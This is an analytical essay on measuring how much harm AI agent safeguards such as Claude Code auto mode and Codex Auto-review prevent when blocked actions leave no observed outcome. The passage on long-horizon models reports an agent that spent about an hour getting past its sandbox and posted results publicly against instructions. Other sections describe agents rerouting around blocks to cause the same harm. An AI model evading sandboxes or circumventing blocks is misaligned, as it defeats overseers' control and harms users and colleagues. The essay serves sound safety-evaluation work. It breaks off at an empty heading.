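# Selective labels in agent safeguards: estimating harm when blocked actions have no observed outcome

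## What goes unrecorded when an agent action is blocked

Selective labels are outcomes that a dataset records only for the cases an earlier decision let through. Statisticians have studied them in bail, lending and fraud screening, where nobody learns how the refused cases would have turned out. The same problem arises when a safeguard blocks an AI agent's action. The log records the command the agent proposed, the decision, and often a written reason for it, but not what the command would have done. Nobody can therefore tell from the log how much harm the safeguard prevented or how often it was right to block.

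### Agents, proposed actions and gates

A tool-using agent is a language model with access to other software. When a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the model writes a request that names a tool and its inputs, for example to read a file, run a shell command or fetch a web page. This request is only a proposed action until a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next step.

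A gate is a safeguard that allows or blocks a proposed action before it runs. The approver is the person or model that makes this decision in a given case. With coding agents, the approver was at first the user, who had to answer many permission requests. According to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent accept 93% of these requests, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a model as approver instead.

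In Claude Code the feature is called auto mode, and recent versions start most interactive sessions in it. Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* describes the fixed order of checks that each proposed action goes through. First, rules written by the user or an administrator allow or deny any action that matches them. Next, read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory run without review. Both steps have exceptions, but most of the remaining actions, chiefly shell commands and network requests, go to a second model, the classifier, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

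According to the engineering post, the classifier first makes a fast pass, with instructions to err on the side of blocking, and outputs yes or no in a single token. Only if that pass flags the action does the classifier review the same input again, this time reasoning step by step. The input consists mainly of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action, and tool results, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. The classifier compares the action with a list of block rules and exceptions and checks whether the user authorised that particular step. By default it blocks many kinds of action, including production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, and force-pushes, which overwrite the shared history of a code project.

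OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, write to designated folders and run local commands without approval. It must request approval for actions outside the sandbox, such as accessing the network or editing a file elsewhere. When Auto-review is switched on, a separate Codex agent decides these requests instead of the user. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, says this reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript of the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks to gather missing context, though it rarely does. It considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact, then returns a decision with a rationale. It may approve a nominally risky action if the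 user explicitly asked for it.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and say the ratios depend on the use case, the environment and the sandbox settings.

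Someone can check what the 9,993 actions that ran did, for example whether a file still exists, but the 7 blocked actions left no outcome to check. All 7 might have sent a password to a stranger's server, or all 7 might have been clumsy but harmless network calls. The snapshot would show 7 denials out of 720 reviews in either case, and what the agent did next doesn't establish which is true.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells an agent to "cancel my job". The agent queries a shared computing cluster, picks the job whose name matches best, and tries to delete it. Anthropic says auto mode should block this because the job might not be the one the user meant and might belong to somebody else. Depending on whether the match was right, the deletion would have either done what the user wanted or destroyed a colleague's work. The block is sensible given the information available to the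 classifier, but it doesn't show which outcome would have occurred.

### The missing quantity

Some notation helps here. For each proposed action $i$, let $B_i = 1$ if the gate stopped it (a blocked action) and $B_i = 0$ if the gate let it run (an executed action). Let $Y^*_i = 1$ if the action would cause harm when executed, and $Y^*_i = 0$ if it would not. This second quantity is the action's potential harm. It has a value for every action, including those that never run, but the log contains only

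$$Y_i = \begin{cases} Y^*_i & \text{if } B_i = 0,\\ \text{missing} & \text{if } B_i = 1.\end{cases}$$

$Y^*$ measures an action's consequences, not whether the user authorised it or a rule forbade it. An approver can therefore follow its policy exactly and still block an action with $Y^* = 0$, as it would if the job on the cluster really was the user's own. $Y^*$ is also crude, since losing a scratch file and losing a production database both count as 1. An evaluator who cares about the difference can replace the 1 with a severity score, but the score will be missing for the same actions as $Y^*$.

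People usually want to know four things about a gate, and each is a sum over these two variables:

$$\text{prevented harm} = \sum_i B_i Y^*_i \qquad\qquad \text{residual harm} = \sum_i (1-B_i)\,Y^*_i$$

$$\text{block precision} = P(Y^*=1 \mid B=1) = \frac{\sum_i B_i Y^*_i}{\sum_i B_i} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = P(B=1 \mid Y^*=1) = \frac{\sum_i B_i Y^*_i}{\sum_i Y^*_i}$$

Prevented harm is harm that would have occurred without the gate but did not occur with it. Residual harm is harm that occurred despite the gate. Block precision is the share of blocked actions that would have caused harm, and recall is the share of all potentially harmful actions that the gate blocked. Precision and recall can move in opposite directions. For example, a gate that blocks everything has perfect recall but low precision if most actions are harmless.

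Residual harm comes only from executed actions, so it can be measured from the log if somebody notices the damage. Anthropic keeps an internal record of such cases, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. An unnoticed data leak may never be recorded, and then even the estimate of residual harm is too low.

The other three measures, prevented harm, precision and recall, all depend on $H = \sum_i B_i Y^*_i$, the number of harmful actions among those blocked. Prevented harm is $H$ itself, precision is $H/N_B$, and recall is $H/(H+R)$, where $N_B$ is the number of blocked actions and $R$ is residual harm. The log gives $N_B$ and, with the caveat above, $R$, so only $H$ is missing. Treating $H$ as prevented harm also assumes that the agent doesn't cause the same damage by another route after the block. Both companies have published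 accuracy figures for their gates, but these come from collected or synthetic test cases and from traffic that the evaluators presumed mostly harmless or that users had approved. They don't provide $H$ for the blocks in a deployment log.

$N_B$ can include actions that failed to run even though no approver judged them dangerous. Anthropic's documentation says that the classifier's check can run on Anthropic's servers, and that Claude Code denies the action if the server returns no verdict, for instance because the check timed out. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action is dangerous. An evaluator grading the approver's judgment should exclude these cases from $N_B$, but one estimating the total harm prevented should include them, because a timeout also prevents any harm the action would have done.

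### Courts, banks and card payments

The term "selective labels" comes from research on decisions about people. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) defines the problem using the case of a judge who detains a defendant and so never learns whether that person would have returned for the court date. The more recent *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* gives the example of a bank that never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The payments company Stripe warns in its documentation that a merchant whose fraud filter declines a payment cannot know whether the charge would have turned out to be fraudulent.

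In each case, the recorded outcomes do not come from a random sample. The judge released the defendants who looked safe, so only their outcomes were recorded. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, argues that the core problem is that the evaluation data come from the decision system that someone is trying to improve.

Missing outcomes also cause problems in training. According to the abstract for a 2018 talk at the data-science conference PyData, if Stripe trained its fraud models only on charges it had let through, fraud would be under-represented in the training data and new models would "forget" how to detect it. A developer who retrains an agent gate on the outcomes of executed actions runs the same risk.

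Agent gates differ from bail courts in one way that matters a great deal for what anyone can estimate. A court releases many people of most kinds. Judges disagree, and a defendant whom one judge detains might have walked free before the judge next door, so for most detained defendants the records contain released ones with a similar age, charge and history. Those released defendants are at least a starting point for guessing what the detained ones would have done. Statisticians call the condition behind this positivity, or overlap. If $X$ stands for the recorded features of a case, positivity requires

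$$P(B = 0 \mid X = x) > 0 \quad \text{for every kind of case } x.$$

A fixed gate may block every action of a given kind, leaving no outcomes to observe. Deny rules in Claude Code, for example, apply in every mode, even the one that otherwise skips permission checks. If a company writes a deny rule that catches every force-push, its logs will contain no executed force-push, so collecting more logs under the same rule will not help estimate the harm.

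A model as approver is less rigid. The auto-mode classifier blocks force-pushes by default, but it can let one through if the user has named both the action and the branch. Some force-pushes therefore run, so positivity seems to hold. But the ones that run were specified by a user, while the blocked ones were more often initiated by the agent, so the two groups probably aren't equally dangerous. Once the evaluator includes whether the user asked for the action among the features $X$, very little overlap may remain.

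In *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose a gate meant to save compute. A predictor that uses little compute scores each candidate interaction, a model that uses more executes only those that score above a threshold, and the outcomes update the predictor. This loop also produces selective labels, because the predictor gets no outcome for an interaction it rejects, so a mistaken rejection produces no data that could correct it.

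### An invented example

The true $H$ is unknown for any real gate. The following example and all its numbers are invented so that $H$ is known.

In this example, a company's agents propose 90,000 actions, and a scheduler randomly assigns 30,000 to each of three approvers. Each batch contains exactly 150 potentially harmful actions. Real random assignment would make the batches only roughly equal, but the example leaves out chance variation. The approvers differ in how readily they block.

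| Approver | Actions received | Potentially harmful (hidden) | Blocked | Harmful among the blocked (hidden) | Harms executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30,000 | 150 | 150 | 66 | 84 |
| Middle | 30,000 | 150 | 300 | 93 | 57 |
| Strict | 30,000 | 150 | 450 | 111 | 39 |
| Total | 90,000 | 450 | 900 | 270 | 180 |

With the hidden columns included, prevented harm is 270 and residual harm is 180. Block precision is 270/900, or 30%, so 630 of the 900 blocks stopped something harmless. Recall is 270/450, or 60%. Precision falls as approvers get stricter, from 44% for the lenient approver to 31% for the middle one and about 25% for the strict one, while recall rises from 44% to 62% to 74%.

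The evaluator knows how many actions each approver received and that the scheduler assigned them at random, but sees only the blocks and executed harms, not the hidden columns. Given only the totals of 900 blocks and 180 executed harms, $H$ could be anything from 0 to 900, and block precision anything from 0% to 100%. The separate rows are more informative because random assignment gave all three approvers the same mix of actions, so differences in executed harm between them must come from what they blocked.

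## How missing outcomes distort prevented harm and block precision

In the invented example, the gate prevented 270 harms. An evaluator who has only the totals (900 blocks, and 180 harms among 89,100 executed actions) might estimate that number using one of two simple assumptions. Assuming that every blocked action would have caused harm gives 900 prevented harms. Assuming that blocked actions were as likely to cause harm as executed ones gives about 2.

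### Two ways to fill the gap

Counting every block as a prevented harm means replacing $H$ with $N_B$. This overstates prevented harm by $N_B - H$, the number of harmless actions the gate stopped, which is 630 here. Block precision is then 100% whichever actions the gate blocks, and recall appears to be 900/(900 + 180), or 83%, when it is actually 60%.

The error also grows as approvers get stricter. The strict approver prevented 111 harms with 450 blocks, and the lenient one prevented 66 with 150, but this count makes the strict approver look three times as protective. The strict approver's 300 additional blocks prevented 45 more harms, and the other 255 blocks stopped harmless actions. A company that ranked its approvers by this count would push them to block more, whether or not the blocks prevented any harm.

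Some published claims about real gates come close to treating blocks as prevented harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a denial by the classifier, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The denial rate would be the same if every denied action had been harmless. *POLAR* (2026), which tests a gate for customer-service agents, interprets its 1,745 blocked decisions more cautiously. Almost half came from a rule that blocks actions with external side effects by default. The paper notes that nobody labelled the blocks as harmful or benign and that the counts alone don't establish prevented harm.

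The opposite assumption gives blocked actions the harm rate of executed ones. That rate is 180/89,100, or 0.20%, and 0.20% of 900 is 1.8. Write $p_1$ for the true harm rate among blocked actions and $p_0$ for the rate among executed ones. The estimate then falls short by

$$H - N_B\,p_0 = N_B\,(p_1 - p_0),$$

which is zero only if $p_1 = p_0$, that is, if the gate picks out harmful actions no better than chance. In the example $p_1$ is about 150 times $p_0$. The better the gate, the worse this estimate gets: a gate that caught every harmful action would leave $p_0 = 0$, and the evaluator would conclude that it had prevented nothing.

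| Method | Harmful among the blocked | Block precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every block as a prevented harm | 900 | 100% | 83% |
| Give blocks the executed harm rate | about 2 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Truth | 270 | 30% | 60% |

An analyst who drops the blocked actions from a dataset and reports the executed harm rate as the agents' own makes the same assumption, probably without meaning to. In the example, that analyst would report 0.20%, although 450 of the 90,000 proposed actions, or 0.50%, were potentially harmful. Anyone using the lower figure to decide whether the agents still need a gate would underestimate the rate of potentially harmful actions by more than half.

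### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers have a closely related problem called verification bias. Patients first take a quick test, and doctors often send only those who test positive for the slower or more invasive reference test that establishes who has the disease. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives the example of the prostate-specific antigen blood test, where doctors recommend a biopsy only to men above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so there is little information about cancer in men below it.

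*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) works through a hypothetical study of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. A quick test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80 of the 100 sick patients, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 810 of the 900 healthy ones. Doctors verify all 170 positives but only a tenth of the 830 negatives. The verified patients are 80 sick positives, 90 healthy positives, 2 sick negatives and 81 healthy negatives. A researcher who uses only these patients gets a sensitivity of 80/82, or 98%, and a specificity of 81/171, or 47%.

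The share of positives who are really sick comes out correctly, at 80/170 or 47%, because verification depended only on the test result and so didn't distort the sample of positives. This share corresponds to block precision, with a block as the gate's positive result. But while doctors verify the flagged cases and lose track of the cleared ones, a gate's log has outcomes only for the cleared ones, so an evaluator can't calculate precision or recall from it.

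Begg and Greenes published a widely used correction for the medical case in 1983. With $T$ for the test result and $D$ for disease, it rebuilds sensitivity from quantities that verification did not distort:

$$P(T=1 \mid D=1) = \frac{P(D=1 \mid T=1)\,P(T=1)}{P(D=1 \mid T=1)\,P(T=1) + P(D=1 \mid T=0)\,P(T=0)}$$

In Alonzo's example, the numerator is 80/170 × 0.17 = 0.08 and the additional term in the denominator is 2/83 × 0.83 = 0.02, so the formula gives the true value of 80%. For a gate, $T = 1$ becomes $B = 1$ and $D$ becomes $Y^*$, so the formula requires $P(Y^* = 1 \mid B = 1)$, which is block precision, the quantity we are trying to estimate. The correction can extrapolate from a small verified sample to a large group, but it cannot work when none of the group's outcomes were verified.

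A small verified sample would be enough to estimate how many blocked actions were harmful. If somebody could safely run a random 90 of the 900 blocked actions in the invented example, about 27 would turn out harmful, giving an estimate of 27/90 × 900 = 270 for the full set. The sample has to be random, or at least chosen on recorded grounds. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that if doctors also use other information about patients to decide whom to verify, the estimated share of positives who are sick will be wrong too. The same would happen to block precision if an evaluator graded only the blocks that users later overrode, because users chose which blocks to override.

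The distortion can be large. Alonzo describes a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain, in which doctors verified 62.5% of those with a positive stress test and 6.9% of those with a negative one. The estimated sensitivity is 74% using the verified patients alone and 24% after the correction. The corrected figure is also uncertain because it rests on 28 verified negatives, 15 of whom had the disease. If the doctors had verified the negatives who looked most ill, the true sensitivity would be higher than 24%. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that the investigators in 26% of them had not recognised the bias.

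### What the published error rates measure

Anthropic and OpenAI work around the missing outcomes by testing their gates on cases they have already labeled harmful or harmless. The usual measures are the false positive rate (the share of harmless actions the gate blocks) and the false negative rate, or miss rate (the share of harmful actions it lets through). Recall is 100% minus the miss rate. These numbers mean different things depending on where the labels came from.

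In March 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode's classifier had a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. Computing that rate exactly requires knowing which calls were benign, and the post describes no call-by-call labelling. If Anthropic treated all the traffic as benign, 0.4% is the share of calls the classifier blocked, about 40 in all. If 20 of those 40 would have caused harm, the false positive rate would be 0.2%, which is still low, but block precision would be 50% instead of zero. The reported figure is therefore decent evidence that auto mode seldom interrupts ordinary work, but almost no evidence about whether its blocks are justified.

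The same post's 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions in which an agent overstepped what the user wanted. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set excludes any overreach that nobody noticed, so the 83% recall applies only to noticed cases. The labels also concern authorisation more than consequences. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Because the sample is small, with about 9 misses in 52, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, for which Anthropic knew the correct answer because it had written the danger in.

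OpenAI judged its reviewer against users' decisions. In a sample of internal traffic from March 2026, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. The reviewer may have been right to reject some of the other 0.9%, since users approve nearly everything they are shown. Trębacz and colleagues also report a 99.93% approval rate across all actions, but this counts every action that stayed in the sandbox as approved, even though the reviewer never saw those actions.

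Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on synthetic cases because real traffic contains too few dangerous ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the cases of overeager behaviour and 99.3% of the prompt injections, in which hostile text redirects the agent. The injection figure covers remote code execution, stolen secrets and external uploads. It drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to deny. They may well be right, but recall still changes by nine points depending on the definition of harm. A third figure, 96.1% on the MonitoringBench benchmark, measures recall per run rather than per action, because it counts a whole run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it.

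Anthropic's August post reports a larger test, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The gap is large, but the testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose. The developer Willison (2026) points out in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that auto mode still missed 11%, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. The result covers only dangerous commands, so it measures recall and not precision.

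Error rates also change with the mix of actions. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. The classifier checked 160 of the 253 actions that changed something. Among those 160, it missed 70.3% of the harmful actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones, about 80 times Anthropic's false positive rate. Including the actions that skipped the classifier, mostly edits to project files, raises the miss rate to 81.0%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a different workload and don't claim to contradict Anthropic. That seems fair, but it means nobody can apply one company's error rate to another's traffic without checking that the actions are similar.

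Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks for which the correct decision is known in advance. In each task, an innocent-looking command starts a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task also has a safe twin with the same request and the same command, but the tool's code is harmless, so any block on a twin is a mistake. Auto mode, running with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier, blocked 3.9% of the twins, while 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Caper, the gate that the paper proposes, runs each command in a sandbox so that the approver can see what changed before deciding. It blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the twins.

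### From error rates to precision

Even perfectly measured error rates don't determine block precision. Let $r$ be recall, $f$ the false positive rate and $\pi$ the share of all proposed actions that are potentially harmful. Then

$$\text{block precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

If Anthropic's figures of $r = 83\%$ and $f = 0.4\%$ are accurate and 0.1% of 100,000 proposed actions are harmful, the gate blocks 83 of the 100 harmful actions and about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision is then 83/483, or about 17%. If 1% are harmful, it blocks 830 harmful and 396 harmless actions, and its precision is about 68%. Companies with different rates of harmful actions can therefore see very different precision from the same gate, even if its error rates don't change.

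This is hard to see in benchmarks because their designers choose $\pi$. Wu and colleagues made half their tasks dangerous, so about 99% of Caper's blocks were correct if each task counts as one action. If only 0.1% of actions were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 8%.

An evaluator cannot read $\pi$ from the log, because the log contains only the harm from actions that were executed. In the invented example, the true recall is 60% and the true false positive rate is 630/89,550, or 0.70%. With the correct $\pi$ of 0.50%, the formula gives a precision of 30%, but with the executed harm rate of 0.20% it gives about 15%.

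The log does contain one more useful number, the block rate $b$, the share of all proposed actions that the gate stopped. Blocks on harmless actions make up $f(1-\pi)$ of all actions, so

$$\text{block precision} = 1 - \frac{f(1-\pi)}{b} \approx 1 - \frac{f}{b} \quad \text{when } \pi \text{ is small.}$$

In the example, $b$ is 1%, and $1 - 0.70/1$ gives a precision of 30% without knowing $\pi$. So a false positive rate and a block rate from the same traffic would be enough. But the result is very sensitive to $f$. For a gate that blocks 0.5% of actions, precision is about 40% if $f$ is 0.3%, about 20% if $f$ is 0.4%, and zero if $f$ is 0.5%. An $f$ from a test set with a somewhat different mix of actions could easily be off by a tenth of a percentage point. An evaluator who measures $f$ by assuming all the traffic is benign gets $f = b$, and therefore zero precision, whatever the gate blocked.

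### Serious harm in flagged sessions

The August post also compares harm in sessions with and without auto mode, which doesn't require outcomes for blocked actions. Anthropic used sessions from May and June 2026 that came from accounts opted in to data use and that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded the severity of harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning harm such as deleting rows from a production database, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (7 or more) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

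If the two groups of sessions were comparable, this would be good evidence that auto mode leaves less residual harm than manual approval does, though it would still not give the precision of auto mode's blocks. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or the share it flagged in each mode. Suppose that 24 of every 10,000 sessions contain serious unrequested harm in both modes and that the pipeline flags all of them. If it flags 381 sessions in total per 10,000 under manual approval and 1,000 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode made no difference to harm. The pipeline might flag more sessions in auto mode if, for instance, dangerous attempts trigger a flag even when the classifier then blocks them. If it flags a smaller share of sessions in auto mode than under manual approval, auto mode's real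 advantage is larger than the published percentages suggest.

Users also chose their mode, since auto mode became the default only in August. Anthropic recommends that people manually review agent actions that change production infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have done the work most likely to reach severity 7 in manual sessions, which would raise the manual figure even if both approvers were equally good. Session length may have the opposite effect. Auto mode lets agents run longer, so each session contains more actions and more chances for something to go wrong, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. Anthropic could remove the effect of users' choices by randomly assigning the mode among users willing to accept either, and comparing harm across all their sessions instead of only the flagged ones.

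## Defining the outcome of a blocked step when the agent retries or takes another route

An experiment that randomly assigned auto mode would measure harm over whole sessions, whereas block precision is based on judgments of single actions. The two measures can give different results because an agent usually keeps working after a block. It may ask the user, find a safer way to do the task, retry the action, or cause the same damage by another route. Whether the block prevented any harm then depends on which alternative the evaluator compares it with.

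### Three contrasts

Suppose a user tells an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picks a job that belongs to a colleague. The gate blocks the deletion, but the agent then ends the same job with a different request, which the gate allows. In one sense the block stopped a harm, because the deletion would have destroyed the colleague's work, but the colleague lost the work anyway.

Statisticians separate these senses by writing each one as a contrast of potential outcomes, meaning the result under one decision minus the result under another for the same case. Let $S$ be the number of harms that have occurred by the end of the session, with a superscript for the decision that led to it. Three contrasts then come up with gates:

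| Contrast | Definition | Question it answers | Colleague's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | $Y^*_i - 0 = Y^*_i$ | Was the blocked action itself dangerous? | 1 |
| Single-block | $S^{B_i=0} - S^{B_i=1}$ | Did stopping this action reduce harm, given how the agent carried on? | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| No-gate | $S^{\text{off}} - S^{\text{on}}$ | How much harm does having the gate prevent? | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The step contrast subtracts zero for the blocked case because an action that never runs causes no harm. It is the right measure for grading an approver, which has to judge the current action and can't foresee what the agent will try next.

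The single-block contrast changes one decision and leaves the gate in place for the rest of the session. The no-gate contrast removes the gate from the start. They agree in the example, but they would differ if the agent later tried to upload a confidential file to a public site and the gate blocked that too. The single-block contrast for the deletion compares two sessions in which the gate stops the upload, so it remains 0. The no-gate contrast compares the real session with one where the upload goes ahead, so it rises to 1. A company deciding whether to run a gate needs the no-gate contrast.

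For both session contrasts, the evaluator must also decide when the session ends. Anthropic says that auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve some kinds of action, such as sending secrets to an outside service, and that a user who wants to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally. If the user runs the command and the secret leaks, an evaluator who stopped counting at the agent's last action would credit the gate with preventing the leak.

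### Why a block changes later actions

A language model chooses each action using everything in its context, and a denial adds text to that context. Anthropic says Claude Code returns the denial as the result of the tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex similarly receives the reviewer's rationale and may continue only with a materially safer alternative; otherwise it has to stop and ask the user. The block also leaves the environment unchanged. For example, a file the agent tried to delete still exists, which gives the agent a reason to try again.

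Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex continues after a denial and finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. In their snapshot, the agent continued by a safer route after 4 of the 7 denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. They don't explain how they judged a solution acceptable. A safer second attempt is also weak evidence that the first was harmful, because an agent may switch to something safer even when the denial mistakenly blocked a harmless network call.

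How an agent responds to a block depends on the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it was told to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but it spent about an hour getting past the sandbox's restrictions and also published them on a public GitHub repository. Earlier models gave up on that part of the task. OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored it with a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. So a company that measured how often its agents get around blocks would need to measure again after changing the model, even if the gate stayed the same.

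Most gates also limit how many denials an agent can collect:

| System | Limit | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 3 denials in a row, or 20 in the session | Manual approval; a run with no user interface ends |
| Codex Auto-review | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn | The turn ends with a warning |
| OSGuard | 2 retries from the same state | The run ends and counts as a failure |
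| GuardianAgentBench | A configurable number of retries | The gate blocks the call for good and alerts a person |

OSGuard and GuardianAgentBench are benchmarks for agents and their safeguards. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) sends the person the whole interaction history and the feedback the agent received. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) use their limit in an experiment described below.

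These limits can make the step contrast differ from the single-block contrast even when no agent works around a block. Suppose the gate denies three harmless actions in a row, which ends the run, and the agent would otherwise have wiped a database. The third block has $Y^* = 0$, but it prevented a harm by ending the run. The fallback to manual approval in Claude Code could have the opposite effect, because it hands the remaining actions to a person, and Anthropic's paid testers refused far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier blocked. A person who has just seen three denials may well pay closer attention than those testers did, but nobody has published a measurement of that.

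### Counting attempts

Suppose an agent tries three times to delete a production table, the gate blocks every attempt, and the agent gives up. Each attempt would have deleted the table, so the log contains three blocked harmful actions. Without the gate, the first attempt would have deleted the table and the agent would have had no reason to try again. The no-gate contrast, which is the number of tables lost without the gate minus the number lost with it, is therefore 1 − 0 = 1. If the gate had let the third attempt through, the contrast would be 1 − 1 = 0, because the first two blocks would only have delayed the loss.

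Adding up single-block contrasts doesn't solve the problem. If any one of the three attempts runs, the table is gone, and if none runs, it survives. Each block therefore has a contrast of 1, and the sum is 3. This happens because each contrast takes the other two blocks as given. To get contributions that do add up, an evaluator can imagine switching the gate off at later and later points. Let $G_k$ be the harm in the session if the gate works for the first $k$ attempts and is off from then on. Then

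$$G_0 - G_3 = (G_0 - G_1) + (G_1 - G_2) + (G_2 - G_3).$$

Here $G_0 = G_1 = G_2 = 1$ and $G_3 = 0$, so the contributions are 0, 0 and 1, and the last block gets all the credit. That would be a strange way to grade the approver, since the last decision was no better than the first two, but the contributions sum to the no-gate contrast, which is the correct total for the session.

How often agents repeat a blocked call depends partly on the denial message. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that checks every call against formally written rules, using customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. The rules were the same in both conditions, but in one the denial message said only that the call had not run, while in the other it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. With the fuller message, agents repeated fewer blocked calls, and the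 number of recovered actions rose from 34 to 48. An evaluator who counted every blocked call as a prevented harm would also count the repeats, and so would conclude that the gate prevented more harm when its message was less helpful.

Retries also affect block precision. If a gate blocks three attempts at one harmful deletion and one attempt at a harmless upload, precision is 3/4 when counting calls and 1/2 when counting distinct actions. Both figures are valid, but the first measures how often the approver was right, while the second is closer to how often the gate blocked a separate harm. Evaluators should state which count they use and group attempts by their effect (which file or account would change, and how), because an agent can seek the same effect with a different-looking command.

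### Net prevented harm in the invented example

In the invented example, the 270 blocked harmful actions are attempts at 270 different harms, so retries don't inflate the count. Rerouting does inflate it, because after 54 of those blocks the agent causes the same harm another way. After 9 of the 630 blocks on harmless actions, the agent tries a workaround that causes a new harm. These 63 harms come from actions that the gate allowed, so they are already among the 180 executed harms.

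| Blocked action and what followed | Blocks | Harm if it had run | Harm after the block | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the agent did not cause the harm another way | 216 | 216 | 0 | 216 |
| Harmful, and the agent caused the same harm another way | 54 | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| Harmless, and nothing harmful followed | 621 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, and a workaround caused a new harm | 9 | 0 | 9 | −9 |
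| Total | 900 | 270 | 63 | 207 |

Net prevented harm is 207, about a quarter less than 270. Comparing the company with and without its gate gives the same answer. With the gate, 180 harms occur. Without it, the 270 blocked harms and the 117 executed harms unrelated to a block would have occurred, for a total of 387. The difference is 207. The no-gate total is lower than the 450 potentially harmful actions in the log because agents proposed 63 of those only after the gate had blocked something else. The gate therefore prevented 53% of the harm (207/387), while its recall is 60%.

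The nine new harms seem plausible because Anthropic's August post describes an agent in a similar position. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it. The upload had failed for a technical reason, not because it was denied, but if a gate had mistakenly denied it, the agent would have had the same reason to look for somewhere else to put the report.

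Every rerouted harm lowers the total by one, whether the original block was harmful or harmless. If $D$ is the number of executed harms that would not have occurred without an earlier block, then

$$\text{net prevented harm} = H - D.$$

If an evaluator knows that $D = 63$ but otherwise has only the totals, $H$ could be anywhere from 0 to 900, so net prevented harm is between −63 and 837. At the lower bound, the gate blocked nothing dangerous and led its agents to cause 63 harms they would otherwise have avoided. $D$ is easier to study than $H$ because it concerns actions that ran, but the evaluator still has to trace each harm back to a block and judge whether the agent would have caused it anyway. Counting every harm that follows a block in the same session would overstate $D$.

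Criminologists have a similar problem, which they call displacement. Suppose police concentrate their patrols on a few streets, and burglaries there fall by 30 but rise by 10 on the surrounding streets because some burglars moved. The patrols then prevented 20 burglaries, not 30. Evaluators of such patrols therefore also measure crime in a buffer zone around the targeted streets. Sometimes crime falls there too, which is called a diffusion of benefits. For a gate, the later actions in the session correspond to the buffer zone. A block can also improve these actions, for instance if it leads the agent to ask the user about its whole plan. Measuring them can still miss some displacement, because a user may run the blocked command by hand after the agent has stopped, just as a burglar may move beyond the buffer zone.

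### Running the same tasks with and without the safeguard

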